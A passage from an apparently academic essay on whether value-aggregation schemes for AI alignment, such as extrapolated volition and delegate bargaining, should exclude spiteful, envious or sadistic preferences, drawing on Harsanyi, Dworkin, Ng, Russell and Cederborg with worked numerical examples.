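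Yudkowsky invented both men, though, and each changes his mind because of something else he already cares about. The printout refutes the campaigner's belief that he acts out of goodness, but this gives him a reason to drop the ban only if he wants to act out of goodness. A man who read the same printout and thought "yes, I can't stand them" would have learned something about himself and kept his preference. Likewise, the talk about civilizations persuades an avenger who cares more about civilizations than about the Capulets.

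People who take revenge may not be thinking about consequences at all. A 2019 review by Jackson and co-authors, summarized by Macé and colleagues, found that people deciding how to take revenge do not consciously consider deterrence, and may act in ways that make no sense as deterrence. Like the torture victim, such people could accept every argument about consequences and still want revenge. But the finding describes people who have not reflected, so it is only weak evidence of what they would want if they did. A person who learned that her vengefulness went beyond its original use as a deterrent might come to see it as a leftover, or she might be unmoved, as parents are when they learn why evolution made them love their children.

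Many people have continued to believe that sinners deserve eternal torment even after careful thought. Thomas Aquinas argued that the saints in heaven will rejoice at the punishment of the damned, though only because they see in it God's justice and their own escape. Better information might remove the wish for eternal torment, but people can believe that a cruel person deserves to suffer without believing anything about God, and philosophers who know the standard arguments still disagree about it.

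Wei Dai, who writes about AI alignment, doubts that most people would use extra time and knowledge as Yudkowsky's examples assume. In the forum post *Morality is Scary* (2021), he argues that only a small minority are eager to reason their way to better values. He fears that many others hold their moral views as part of a competition for status, in which a group may honour its strictest and fiercest members. A man who hates heretics because his community admires him for it might use greater intelligence to express that hatred in ways that win more admiration. A commenter on another forum post, *The goal should be to cause the future to be great*, denies that all human values would converge on reflection. Neither writer offers measurements, but if they are right, the values people reach on reflection depend on the values they start with.

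Self-control presents a similar difficulty. Arbital concedes that giving people more of it raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others. If Ben hates his brother and is ashamed of it, he might use the added self-control to overcome his hatred, but a man who considers pity a weakness might use it to overcome his pity.

The designers could remove any remaining hostility by stipulating that nobody in a proper frame of mind wants another person to suffer. Harsanyi's definition is loose enough to allow this, but Heath (1988), in *von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, argues that even setting aside choices made in rashness or strong excitement makes the theory inconsistent and potentially hostile to individual freedom. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng goes further than Harsanyi in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness* (1999), calling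 a preference irrational if it departs from the person's own happiness for any reason except ignorance or concern for others. His examples include revenge that leaves the avenger less happy and benefits nobody else, but his standard would not remove revenge that the avenger enjoys. It would also give up preference autonomy, because happiness would replace the person's own wants as the final test.

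Harsanyi accepts that hostile preferences may remain after correction, since they "may very well be" a person's true ones, and he gives a separate reason for leaving them out.

### The argument from goodwill

His reasoning has four steps:

1. People have moral commitments to one another because of a general goodwill and sympathy.
2. Goodwill toward Ann gives nobody a reason to help her hurt Ben out of malice.
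3. Her wish to hurt Ben therefore has no claim on anyone's help, and a collective decision should give it no weight.
4. Goodwill toward her continues in every other respect, so the rest of what she wants counts as much as anyone else's wants.

Harsanyi writes that a hostile person remains a member of the moral community, but "not with his whole personality". If Ann hates Ben, she keeps her claim to food, safety and a share of the world's resources, but her hatred gives no extra weight to outcomes in which he does badly.

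Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences makes the greatest difference when many people enjoy one person's suffering. Suppose 100 spectators would each gain 1 unit of welfare from watching a torture that takes 50 units from the victim. If their enjoyment counts, the torture raises total welfare by 50 units, and the victim would be protected only if there were fewer than 50 spectators. Excluding that enjoyment protects the victim regardless of the size of the crowd.

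Harsanyi's best-known argument for utilitarianism would favour the torture. He identified moral judgements with the preferences people would have if they thought they had an equal chance of being anyone in society, with that person's tastes and values (Weymark 2013, *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*). An observer with 100 chances in 101 of being a spectator and one of being the victim would expect to gain about 0.5 units from the torture. This result depends on the premise, spelled out in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025), that the observer must rank outcomes just as the person whose place she takes would rank them. To keep excluding antisocial preferences, Harsanyi has to let the observer take on the spectators' other tastes but not their cruelty. He can reply that the observer is meant to be sympathetic, and that sympathy for a spectator does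 not extend to his cruelty. He then has to rely on the goodwill argument, because the equal chance of being anyone cannot justify the exclusion.

The second step is the most disputed. Goodwill toward Ann seems to include wanting her to be pleased, so if Ben's pain would please her, that might be a small reason to cause it, though one outweighed by goodwill toward Ben. Ordinary affection does not seem to work like this. A mother who loves both her sons does not count the elder's enjoyment of hitting the younger as a minor reason to let him. A critic can answer that she ignores it because she knows that indulging him would make him crueller. That reason would concern the effects of indulging him, so his pleasure might still be worth something in itself.

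### Blocking outcomes or filtering wishes

A society can protect Ben by giving him rights, without examining Ann's motives. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who would prefer not to read a certain book, but wants even more strongly that Ms B should not read it. If only the strength of a wish matters, his wish about her reading counts for more than his wish about his own. If each person has a right to decide what to read, his wish about B has less importance or none, whatever his motive. Under Harsanyi's test, the motive matters. The test excludes A's wish if he wants to spoil B's evening, but counts it if he sincerely believes that the book would harm her, because he then bears her no ill will.

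The philosopher Robert Goodin compared the two methods in *Laundering Preferences* (1986). Rights filter outputs by forbidding certain decisions however many people want them, while laundering filters inputs by removing certain wishes before anyone adds them up. The methods can give different results when no right applies. Ben may have a right not to be assaulted, but he probably has no right to have the new clinic built in his district instead of another one. If the town counts his neighbours' hatred when it chooses a site, he can lose the clinic without any of his rights being violated.

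Goodin also observes that people often launder their own preferences in public debate, putting forward the wishes they are prepared to defend and keeping the mean ones to themselves. The "decent envier", who would not act on his envy even in secret, might be grateful to a delegate who left it out, because the exclusion carries out his own considered choice. This reasoning does not apply to a fanatic who is proud of his hostility, or to someone who has not laundered his preferences but keeps quiet only because he fears his neighbours.

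### Counting some people twice

Ronald Dworkin's argument in *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977) is based on equal treatment rather than goodwill. He distinguished personal preferences, which concern one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, from external ones, which are "preferences for assignment of goods and opportunities to others" (quoted in Ng). In his example, a town can build a swimming pool or a theatre, and some people who never swim want the pool because they admire athletes. Suppose 40 people want to swim, 50 want to see plays, and 20 admirers would use neither building. The pool wins 60 to 50 if the admirers' preferences count, but loses 50 to 40 if they don't. Dworkin calls counting them a form of double counting, because each swimmer benefits from his own preference and from someone else's pleasure in his success.

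If 20 people who despise theatregoers take the place of the admirers, the pool wins by the same margin. The theatregoers then lose because of what others think of them, which was Dworkin's main worry.

The charge of double counting is doubtful as arithmetic, since the town counted each of the 110 residents once and Dworkin's remedy leaves 20 of them without a say. His argument works better as a claim about what a person's share should depend on. A procedure meant to treat everyone as an equal fails to do so if Ben gets less just because his neighbours think less of him.

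Ng gives the arithmetic a firmer basis by separating people's welfare, by which he means their happiness, from their preferences. In his example, one person, here called Ann, cares only about her own welfare, and another, Ben, cares about his own plus half of hers. The first outcome gives Ann 2 units of welfare and Ben 7, for a total of 9. The second gives Ann 6 and Ben 2, for a total of 8. Adding up preferences instead ranks the second outcome higher, by 11 to 10, because it counts Ann's welfare one and a half times, once in her preference and half in Ben's.

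Malice causes the opposite error. If Ben subtracts half of Ann's welfare, hers counts only half as much as his. An outcome that gave her 8 and him 2 would then score 6, below the first outcome's 8, although its total welfare is higher. If three people each subtract half of Ann's welfare, its weight falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and hurting her raises the score.

Ng proposes adding up people's welfare and ignoring whatever else they want for one another, but he still counts how they feel. He imagines drawing lots to decide which of two people will die, one without close friends and one whose many relatives love her. Most people would hope that the second survives, because her death would cause more grief. Ng argues that counting this grief is not double counting, because a mother's sorrow at her child's death is part of her own welfare even though it concerns someone else.

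To isolate concern for others that never affects a person's own feelings, Ng describes a choice between two buttons. One gives you an almost unimaginably happy life and sends everyone else to hell. The other gives you a very slightly less happy life and everyone else a pleasant one. You will not remember the choice, so guilt cannot reduce your happiness. Ng thinks most people would press the second button, giving up a little of their own welfare for others. A purely malicious person would instead give up a little happiness to send everyone else to hell, knowing that he would never remember it.

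Ng would exclude that kind of malice, but he would count the pleasure of someone who gloats. In his example of drawing lots, suppose neither person has loving relatives but one has a hundred enemies who would be delighted by her death. By Ng's reasoning their delight counts, so other things being equal it would be better if she died. Harsanyi's exclusion prevents this result, and Dworkin's seems to as well. Ng adds that decision-makers may have to ignore many such feelings in practice, because they are hard to measure and counting them would have bad side effects. This protection is weaker because it would lapse if an AI could measure the feelings accurately.

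### The sadist's pleasure

In 1961 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart defended the value of the gloating spectator's pleasure, and Harsanyi cites him as holding the view contrary to his own. Smart imagined a universe with a single conscious being, who wrongly believes that others exist and are in terrible pain, and who is delighted by the thought. He judged this universe better than an empty one, and better than one in which the being has the same delusion but grieves, because the deluded sadist is happy and there is nobody for him to harm. Smart suggested that people recoil from him because the sadists they know of do harm, so they have learned to condemn the pleasure together with its usual effects.

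Someone who agrees with Harsanyi can accept what Smart says about this case, because Harsanyi's argument concerns helping one person to hurt another, and here there is no other person. The two views conflict when the victim is real and beyond help. Suppose a man died in agony a century ago, and Ben enjoys reading about it. Smart would say that Ben's enjoyment makes the world very slightly better. Harsanyi's reason for excluding antisocial preferences gives no clear answer, because nobody has to hurt the dead man for Ben to enjoy the story.

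A utilitarian who counts pleasure can usually please a sadist without hurting anyone. If Ben wants only the thrill of seeing someone suffer, a powerful AI could give it to him with a convincing film. If he wants real suffering, the film would satisfy him only while he believed it. Harsanyi's standard of true preferences assumes that Ben knows the facts, so by that standard the film gives him nothing he wants. A utilitarian who counts true preferences therefore has to exclude Ben's wish or weigh it against a real person's pain.

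### When nobody prefers the result

In *Fairness versus Welfare* (2002), Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell defended counting every preference. They argued that policy should depend only on people's well-being, defined broadly enough to include the satisfaction of tastes that others find repugnant. They objected that an analyst who excludes a preference replaces the values of the people affected with his own. They had earlier proved that any method of assessing policies that gives weight to something besides individual well-being will, under a mild continuity condition, sometimes favour a policy that makes everyone worse off.

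Suppose Ann and Ben are dividing one unit and both have an s of 1.5, so each subtracts 1.5 times the other's share from their own. If each gets half a unit, each values the deal at 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so both would prefer a breakdown that leaves them with nothing. A procedure that ignores their spite would still split the unit equally, and it is hard to say for whose sake it would do so.

The example is especially awkward for Harsanyi, because one of his proofs of utilitarianism starts from the premise that whatever is better for everyone is better overall. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk state this premise in terms of what is good for people instead of what they prefer, and point out that the theorem assumes nothing about what well-being consists of. On this reading, the premise is compatible with excluding antisocial preferences, as long as Ann's loss is not good for Ben. But Harsanyi made a person's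 own preferences the final test of what is good for that person. He could consistently say that the breakdown is better for both Ann and Ben by that test and that nobody has any reason to provide it. The best outcome overall would then no longer be the one that is best for everyone.

Someone who counts every preference can still support ignoring spite because rewarding it has bad effects. In the same essay, Harsanyi judges moral rules by what would happen if everyone knew about them, and he defends keeping promises because people would otherwise stop relying on them. By this test, a rule that gives weight to spite encourages people to become spiteful. As in the group of ten, one person can gain by doing so, but if everyone does, their shares stay the same and they are less satisfied with them. A rule that ignored spite could therefore leave people better satisfied, even when spiteful satisfaction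 is counted.

This argument makes no moral judgement about spite, so Kaplow and Shavell could accept it. It applies only as far as people can change their preferences in response to the rule. If the AI used people's values as they stood before the procedure was announced, ignoring spite would discourage nobody from being spiteful, and there would have to be some other reason to ignore it.

### A moral premise

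Sen and Williams object that Harsanyi's exclusion of antisocial preferences does not follow from the theory he adds it to. They use "welfarism" for the view that an outcome is as good as the satisfaction it contains. A welfarist can correct mistakes, because people who want something by mistake will not be satisfied when they get it. After that correction, one satisfied preference should be as good as another of the same strength. They conclude that Harsanyi's motive for the exclusion is a simple moral one.

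They also argue that no purely formal rule would pick out the right preferences. A rule against wishes that conflict with other people's wishes would exclude the wishes of anyone competing for a job. A rule against wishes that refer negatively to other people's preferences would exclude many moral attitudes, including Harsanyi's own objection to envy. Once moral views decide which preferences count, the exclusions might spread. Many utilitarians think that other moral outlooks rest on confusion, so they could discount any preference that comes from one. Harsanyi concedes part of this in a footnote. He regards his exclusion as a special case of a principle from the philosopher Leonard Nelson, who distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests, but he admits that Nelson gave no clear criterion for telling them apart.

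Their more technical objection is that utility numbers measure a whole set of preferences, so if some are removed, the rest may have no definite size. Suppose Ben has the following values.

| | Ann is poor | Ann is rich |
|---|---|---|
| Ben is rich | 10 | 4 |
| Ben is poor | 2 | 0 |

Ben is hostile, since he prefers Ann to be poor whatever happens to him. But being rich is worth 8 to him if she is poor and only 4 if she is rich, because her wealth spoils his enjoyment of his own. If the procedure removes his hostility, it is unclear whether his own wealth should count as 8, 4 or something in between. The formula x − s·y avoids this problem because Ben's concern for himself is a separate term.

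Harsanyi can answer the charge that he relies on a moral premise by pointing out that he never hid it. He ends the essay by denying that reason alone can make anyone care about others. He says one can prove only what people should do if they already want to serve common human interests, so the commitment to goodwill has to come first. The objection has more force against anyone who presents the exclusion of hostile preferences as neutral. Yudkowsky wanted to keep the programmers' moral opinions out of the AI's goals, and designers who deleted those preferences would be adding one of their own opinions before the negotiation began.

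But counting every preference isn't neutral either. When a procedure gives weight to Ben's spite, Ann receives less than she otherwise would, and the designers have decided that his feelings about her are a good enough reason. Whether they count spite or exclude it, they are making a moral judgment about whether one person's hatred can reduce another's share.

### Kindness to those without a delegate

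Dworkin's argument and Ng's apply to kind preferences about other people as much as to hostile ones. An admirer's wish for the swimmers to have their pool and an enemy's wish for the theatregoers to lose their theatre are both external preferences. According to Ng, Harsanyi himself suggested in 1995 that social decisions should exclude all external preferences, including altruistic ones.

Ignoring kind preferences is less harmful than it sounds when the people who receive the kindness are already part of the procedure. If Ann wants her daughter to do well and the daughter's welfare already counts in full, it still counts in full when Ann's wish is ignored. Ignoring the wish only prevents children with devoted parents from counting for more than orphans.

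The loss is greater for those whose welfare the procedure does not count directly. A rule against all external preferences would disregard the concern of the minority that Yudkowsky expected to bargain on behalf of animals, which have no delegates of their own. Future people would also have no delegates if only the living took part. Ng mentions that the "others" for whom a person feels concern could include animals. A procedure limited to human delegates would depend entirely on that concern to take animals into account, unless it counted their welfare directly.

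The goodwill argument avoids this problem because it treats the two kinds of concern differently. Goodwill toward Ann gives others a reason to help her feed a stray dog, but no reason to help her kick it. However, it requires someone to judge motives, which Dworkin's rule avoids by excluding every preference about what others get. If the AI can identify motives reliably, Harsanyi's version therefore does less damage in a negotiation where many of those affected cannot take part.

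### Retribution, envy and unfairness

Harsanyi's list of antisocial preferences includes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, but not retribution. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* also separates spite, envy and malice from "altruistic punishment", which is punishing someone for breaking a social norm. But Cederborg's fanatics also believe they are punishing wrongdoers, so a rule that excluded antisocial preferences but exempted every sincere wish to punish would exempt theirs.

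The fanatics would also reject Harsanyi's first step. A retributivist believes that justice creates separate duties, alongside goodwill or above it, and that giving the guilty less than they deserve is wrong even if it is kind. Harsanyi has no argument that would persuade him, because Harsanyi himself holds that moral discussion is possible only between people who share some basic commitments. A torture victim who wants her torturer to suffer could make the same objection, and many people would side with her. The designers might allow punishment up to a limit that most people accept, but they would then be choosing that limit for reasons other than goodwill.

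Resentment is an odd item on the list because it includes a moral complaint that may be correct. Envy is usually harder to defend. *The Value of Envy* collects some of the charges against it, including claims by historians and psychologists that envy of imagined Jewish power was a central motive for the Nazi persecutions. But the paper also argues that the wholly negative verdict on envy depends on an incomplete understanding of the emotion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a widely though not universally held view that envy comes from people's tendency to judge their own well-being by comparing it with others'. If that is right, an envious person may be noticing an injustice or only that others have more.

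Suppose the worker whose colleague earned more now earns 11 and he earns 14 for the same job. Her envy is α = 1, so she values the situation at 11 − 3 = 8. Cutting his pay to 11 would raise that to 11, and raising hers to 14 would raise it to 14. If the procedure ignores her envy, it counts the pay cut as worth 0 to her instead of 3, and the raise as worth 3 instead of 6. That seems right for the pay cut, because her only interest in it was his loss, but it also halves the value of her raise.

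Whether the procedure should have discarded her envy depends on why he earns more. If he works longer hours, she has no complaint, and the lost 3 units were only discomfort at his success. If the employer pays women less, her envy coincided with a real injustice, and the procedure has discarded the only sign of it in her preferences. The remedy is to consider the complaint separately from the envy. Her delegate could argue that equal work deserves equal pay, and other people could judge that claim without knowing or caring how she feels about her colleague. She would also have to accept the claim if she were the one earning 14, whereas her envy would disappear.

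This defence of excluding antisocial preferences assumes that the procedure has a separate way to consider complaints about fairness. If it considers only preferences, removing envy and resentment also removes evidence of unfair treatment, which mostly harms those who have least. Much of what looked like envy in the ultimatum experiments was probably a complaint about unfairness.

### Russell's proposal for machines

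The computer scientist Stuart Russell applied Harsanyi's exclusion to the design of AI in *Human Compatible* (2019). He wants machines to learn what people prefer and help them get it. Much as the economists do, he describes Ann's overall satisfaction as her own well-being plus some multiple of Ben's. The multiple is positive if she cares about him and negative if she enjoys his misery. Russell follows Harsanyi and suggests that the machine give negative preferences of this kind no weight. He presents this as an exception to his general rule that designers should not put their own values into the machine.

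Russell then adds envy, which makes Ann unhappy in proportion to Ben's lead over her, and pride, which makes her happy in proportion to hers over him. Write w_A and w_B for Ann's and Ben's own well-being, C for how much she cares about him, and E and P for the strength of her envy and pride. In his simplest version, her overall satisfaction is

U = w_A + C·w_B − E(w_B − w_A) + P(w_A − w_B),

which is the same as

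U = (1 + E + P)·w_A + (C − E − P)·w_B.

Envy and pride therefore reduce the weight on Ben's well-being just as sadism does. An argument for ignoring sadism seems to apply to them too, but Russell is much more hesitant to ignore them. Few people are sadists, but much of what ordinary people want, from smart clothes to prestigious jobs, matters to them partly because others have less of it. A machine that ignored these preferences would disregard much of what people care about.

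The formula can also hide Ann's concern for Ben. Suppose C is 0.3 and E and P are 0.2 each. The weight on Ben's well-being is then −0.1 and the weight on her own is 1.4, so she makes the same choices as a slightly spiteful person with an s of about 0.07. A machine that replaced the negative weight with zero would treat her as selfish. If it removed only her envy and pride, it would treat her as willing to give up 0.3 units of her own well-being to give Ben one more. The machine cannot determine from her choices alone which description is correct, since a person with no envy or pride and a small amount of real spite would make the same choices.

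## Applying an exclusion inside a negotiation

Russell's machine adds up what people want, so its designers can ignore Ann's sadism by leaving one term out of the sum. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), a critique of this approach, says that its advocates usually appeal to Harsanyi's theorem that an AI meeting the standard conditions for rational choice must maximize a weighted sum of people's utilities. The theorem does not specify the weights, and Harsanyi argued separately that they should be equal.

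Harsanyi's argument for excluding spiteful preferences doesn't seem to apply to bargaining, where a party's influence comes from its ability to refuse a deal. He argued that goodwill toward Ann gives nobody a reason to help her hurt Ben. But Ben concedes to a spiteful Ann because he needs her agreement, not out of goodwill. If they own a farm together and she would rather leave it fallow than see him profit, he may have to offer her more than half the harvest, whatever anyone thinks of her motives.

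In a negotiation among delegates, unlike on the farm, the designers create much of the power to refuse. Under the random-dictator baseline, a fanatic can frighten the heretics only because the designers have given him a chance of controlling the AI. Giving him that chance helps him hurt them, so Harsanyi's argument applies to it, but not to power that people already have, such as weapons or a rival AI project.

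### Three places to exclude a wish

Designers could remove the wish to harm from the utility function that a delegate represents, so that Ann's delegate bargains for x instead of x − s·y. Russell proposes this for sadism, pride and envy together in slides posted by the Future of Life Institute (2019), though his book of the same year is more hesitant about pride and envy.

They could instead restrict the outcomes that delegates may propose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes such a rule, based on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, that would let people use AI however they wish as long as they do not harm others. A third possibility is to keep harm out of the disagreement point.

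In the 1% example, the spiteful group would inflict harm H on the others if it won the draw, so the others' fallback was 0.99 − 0.01H. If the designers remove the wish to harm from the delegates' utility functions, a delegate who won would keep all the resources. H is then 0 and the others' fallback is 0.99, so they refuse to give the group more than 0.01. The group can expect 0.01 from the draw, so it refuses to take less. The only possible deal gives the group, which is 1% of the population, 1% of the resources. The result is the same under every bargaining rule considered earlier, because no surplus is left to divide.

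The table shows the group's share for each place of exclusion when s = 0.5, H = 100 and each person has equal weight.

| Where the designers exclude the wish to harm | Fallback: a random dictator decides | Fallback: nobody gets anything |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Only from the outcomes delegates may propose | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| Only from the disagreement point | 0.01 | 0.34 |
| From utility functions during the talks, but not when working out the fallback | 0.02 | 0.01 |
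| From utility functions throughout | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Restricting proposals changes nothing here, because the deals already only divided resources. The others made concessions to avoid the harm in the fallback, which the restriction leaves in place. For Cederborg's heretics, the restriction could even be dangerous. His fanatics care only about punishment, so a ban on proposing it would remove every deal they might accept. If the draw really took place, they would take their 1% chance of inflicting the maximum punishment. In the parliament, the ballots make up the fallback, so the designers would have to ban ballots for punishment as well as deals that include it.

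A restriction on outcomes is still useful against a majority. If 51% can pass anything they like, they don't need to threaten anyone, and only a limit on what they may choose protects the other 49%.

Removing harm from the disagreement point works when the fallback is a random dictator, but not when a breakdown in negotiations leaves everyone with nothing. The second fallback contains no deliberate harm to remove, but spiteful people still enjoy the others' loss, which gives them an advantage in the negotiation. Only changing their delegates' utility functions removes this advantage, and it also stops them from taking an extra share of the gains from cooperation.

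Changing utility functions does not stop someone who would harm others without wanting to. The person who would fill the world with unbearable noise is not hostile, so his delegate keeps the wish. If people like him made up 1% of the population and would settle for resources, they would still get 0.02 under the random dictator, because the others would fear the noise as much as they feared Hell. To prevent this, the designers would have to keep severe harm out of the fallback whatever its motive, so they need to restrict both the fallback and the utility functions.

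### A say over preferences about oneself

Cederborg proposes a change to the utility functions that doesn't require anyone to identify hostility. Under the rule in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, the AI counts a preference about Steve only if it is a concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of its being counted. Everyone in the group has the same protection. On any ordinary reading, the fanatics' delegates could no longer vote for the maximum punishment, so the heretics' delegates would have no reason to accept a lesser one.

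The rule excludes more than Harsanyi's does. If the neighbours want Dave to stop cracking his knuckles because they dislike the sound, they bear him no ill will, but their wish still needs his approval. The rule excludes less than Dworkin's, which would also ignore kind wishes.

If a man robs Ann and refuses to be punished, her wish to see him suffer does not count, because it is not a concern for his well-being and he doesn't approve of it. Her wish not to be robbed again counts in full because it is about herself. The AI could act on it by restraining him or guarding her house. Many people would accept this result for a burglar but not for a torturer, whose victim would get safety without anything she would call justice. The rule also depends on what the offender *would* approve. If the AI consults his extrapolated volition, a man who would come to feel remorse might accept punishment,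 while one who would remain unrepentant would not, so the AI might punish only the better man.

The rule still counts paternalistic preferences, because a concern for someone's well-being doesn't need that person's approval. A father's wish that his adult daughter leave her partner counts if he believes she would be happier, even if she objects. An inquisitor's wish to save a heretic's soul by burning him also counts, unless extrapolation corrects the belief behind it. Dave would lose his protection too if everyone else wanted to change him for the sake of his joints.

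Requiring approval for every preference about a person would close this gap. The daughter would lose little, because her own delegate already bargains for her well-being. Infants are a harder case, though under extrapolated volition they would probably approve of most of what their parents want for them.

Hostility can also be aimed at something Steve loves. If Ann wants a wilderness ruined because Steve cares about it, her wish does not mention him. Cederborg points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* that a clever AI that wanted to hurt Steve could target whatever he cares about. Applying the rule therefore requires asking why Ann wants the wilderness ruined. If she would lose interest as soon as Steve stopped caring about it, her wish is about him.

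That test would also block the fanatics' plan to torment minds created for a heretic to care about, but it would not protect such minds from someone with no grudge against any living person. In an Arbital thought experiment, 90% of humanity would, even after extrapolation, endorse a world in which they could own artificial people as slaves. Cederborg's rule gives a say only to the individuals from whom the AI takes its goals, so protecting created minds would require extending the rule to anyone the AI might create.

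People can describe their spite as a love of justice. A fanatic might say he only wants the world to have an ethical ruler. The AI could still count his wish as being about the heretics, since whether it is satisfied depends on what happens to them. But by that standard, Ann's wish for a quiet street is about the neighbour who plays the drums, so he could veto it. A narrow definition of "about" would let hostile people get around the rule by redescribing what they want, while a broad one would give everyone a veto over other people's ordinary interests.

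Spite can also look like a taste for scarce goods. Suppose Ann values a lake at 10, but would value it at only 2 if Ben did not want it. The other 8 units depend on Ben wanting the lake, and an AI with this information might count only the 2. But the 8 may have nothing to do with spite. Ann may think Ben is a good judge of lakes, or she may want to share the lake with him. The AI would need information about the reason for the difference as well as its size. If it had both, Ann would gain nothing by falsely claiming to love lakes.

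### Whether the AI would still do what the group wants

Cederborg accepts that an AI with this rule would no longer do what a group wants. It would leave Dave alone even though everyone else wants him changed. Cederborg does not see this as a loss because, he argues, a group has no will until somebody chooses a method for combining its members' wishes, and different methods give quite different results. A rule that protects individuals therefore does not override anything that already existed. He compares a group and its members to a person and his cells. Someone who wants to be uploaded to a computer may be content for all his cells to die, and nobody would conclude that he was mistaken about what he wanted. Similarly, there is no particular reason to expect that doing what a group wants will be good for its members.

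People, unlike cells, have opinions about how a group should treat its members, and the comparison leaves out this important difference. Cederborg's example excludes such opinions by stipulating that nobody cares about autonomy. In a real population, many people would want Dave left alone on principle, and an AI that did what they wanted might protect him. Cederborg can reply that Dave would then be safe only as long as enough other people held that principle.

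Cederborg also claims that, without a say over preferences about himself, Steve has no reason to expect the AI to want to help him rather than hurt him. This is too strong, because few people in the experiments harmed a stranger who had done nothing to them and could not hurt them. Steve could reasonably expect most people to wish him well or not to think about him at all. He would still have reason to worry about a procedure that gives more power to the few who wish him harm, and having a say would help protect him from them whatever the majority felt.

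Cederborg calls such a say necessary for safety but not sufficient, and he concedes that it will often be unclear whether a proposal provides it. One commenter objected that the first very capable AIs will probably follow instructions rather than pursue everyone's values. Cederborg replied that people could still use an AI that follows instructions to build one that does pursue everyone's values later.

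### Excluding people by how they would use power

Yudkowsky's proposal on Arbital includes a filter based on what people would do with unchecked power. He suggests it in case most of humanity would endorse slavery. The AI first extrapolates everyone's volition. The extrapolated volition of those who contributed to the project then votes only on whether to accept the result. If it rejects the result, the AI repeats the process, leaving out any parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore the wishes and welfare of others if given unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated volition then votes again, and if it rejects the new result, the AI shuts down.

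Yudkowsky sees "poetic justice" in this exclusion, since anyone who thinks it acceptable to act without regard for others has no grounds for complaint when others exclude him without regard for him. A retributivist could object that he does have regard for others, because he wants everyone, including himself, to get what they deserve.

This filter removes indifference along with hostility. A selfish man who would ignore everyone else if he ruled the world could lose his influence, while an envious woman who would look after others despite her envy would keep hers. The filter can also take more from a person than Harsanyi's exclusion does. If a spoilant would ignore others in everything he did with power, he may lose his delegate altogether, whereas Harsanyi would still give him an equal claim to resources.

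### Capping the harm that counts

Designers who do not want to judge motives could instead limit how much harm can affect the result. In the 1% example with s = 0.5, suppose that no dictator may do the others a harm greater than 1, where a harm of 1 is as bad for them as owning everything would be good. With equal weight for each person, the spiteful group's share falls from 0.35 to 0.013. The group would then gain no more from wanting a harm of 10,000 than from wanting a harm of 1. The cap would apply equally to the person who loves noise.

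A weaker version limits only how much satisfaction a delegate may claim from harming others. If the group's delegates can count no more than 1 unit of harm as a benefit, its share is 0.023. They demand less for giving up their chance at Hell, but the others still fear it, which gives the group some bargaining power.

The designers should not put a cap on how much harm the victims can count. An AI that treated every harm above 1 as equally bad would have no reason to stop a harm of 100 from growing to 10,000.

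A cap on each person's preference may also fail when many people want to harm the same victim. In the example of the 100 spectators, a cap of 0.1 units each would reduce the enjoyment that counts to 10 in total, too little to outweigh the victim's loss of 50. But 501 spectators would outweigh that loss. A limit on the combined weight of all preferences to harm one person would protect him from a crowd of any size.

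Unlike full exclusion, a cap leaves some room for disputed cases. The torture victim's wish for punishment could count up to a limit without anyone deciding whether it was justice or vengeance. But the designers would have to choose the limit, and a small amount of spite would still count.

### Recent proposals for deciding which values count

As of 2026, researchers working on aligning AI with many people disagree about whether to filter values at all. Halpern and Micha (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe the task as finding fair principles for incorporating the diverse values people actually hold. That description includes hostile values unless a further principle excludes them. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences as evidence about what an AI should do, but not as the final standard. It calls for a procedure that can distinguish legitimate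 pluralism from preventable harm.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) are more definite in *Position*. They want developers to train AI to be competent within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. The AI could adapt to different cultures within these limits, but it would not adopt values that violate them. Kazeev and Phan warn that a negotiation among people who hold such values may end up endorsing those values through the procedure itself. Cederborg's parliament is an extreme case of this danger.

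Kazeev and Phan's floor is not designed to filter hostility, and much hostility would pass it. Ann's wish for Ben to have less is not inaccurate, dishonest or unlawful, and an AI could pursue it competently by legal means. Kazeev and Phan grant that their choice comes from a particular tradition, but they answer the charge of cultural bias by arguing that each part of the floor has a benchmark outside anyone's preferences. Accuracy, for example, can be checked against reality. A filter on hostility would be harder to defend this way, because no similar benchmark fixes how much a wrongdoer should suffer, or whether a wish about someone else's life is hostile or moral.

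### The costs of filtering

Even if an AI usually judges motives correctly, most of the people it flags as hostile may be harmless when hostile preferences are rare. Suppose that 1% of people have a hostile preference and the AI classifies 95% of both hostile and harmless people correctly. Out of 10,000 people, it would correctly flag 95 of the 100 hostile ones and wrongly flag 495 of the other 9,900, so about five in six of those flagged would be harmless. Under Harsanyi's exclusion, these harmless people would each lose the influence of one preference, but under a filter that removed whole delegates, they would lose all their influence on the negotiation.

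Some of these errors would probably hurt people with legitimate complaints. Ignoring Ben's envy would restore the 0.1 that it removed from Ann's share when only she had an outside option. That may be right if she earned the option, but if she took it from him by force, his envy was the only thing in the procedure that reduced her advantage. If the designers ignored his envy in that case, they would need to correct the fallback.

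A filter could also weaken deterrence. A warlord who knew that the filter would ignore his victims' wish to punish him could expect the same share of the future as any of them. The designers could avoid this by exempting penalties that people had announced in advance. A filter could also remove the fear of rejection that keeps offers fair, so it would be safer with a rule such as the Nash solution, which does not depend on anyone's willingness to punish a low offer.

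Whoever defines hostility would also have a great deal of power. Kazeev and Phan cite surveys showing majorities opposed to homosexuality in countries that together have well over two billion adults. If designers called this opposition hostility, they would filter out a wish held by a large part of humanity. If they called it a moral view, gay people would have to bargain against it. Cederborg's rule seems to avoid this choice because it relies on gay people's approval, but many opponents would say they are concerned for gay people's well-being.

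Yudkowsky worries about a similar temptation for anyone who can check an AI's extrapolated values before it acts on them. He imagines ancient Greeks who look at the result and are horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. One of his suggestions is to let a single person inspect the result and say only "proceed" or "stop". The inspector then couldn't rewrite the values, but somebody would still have to write the filter.

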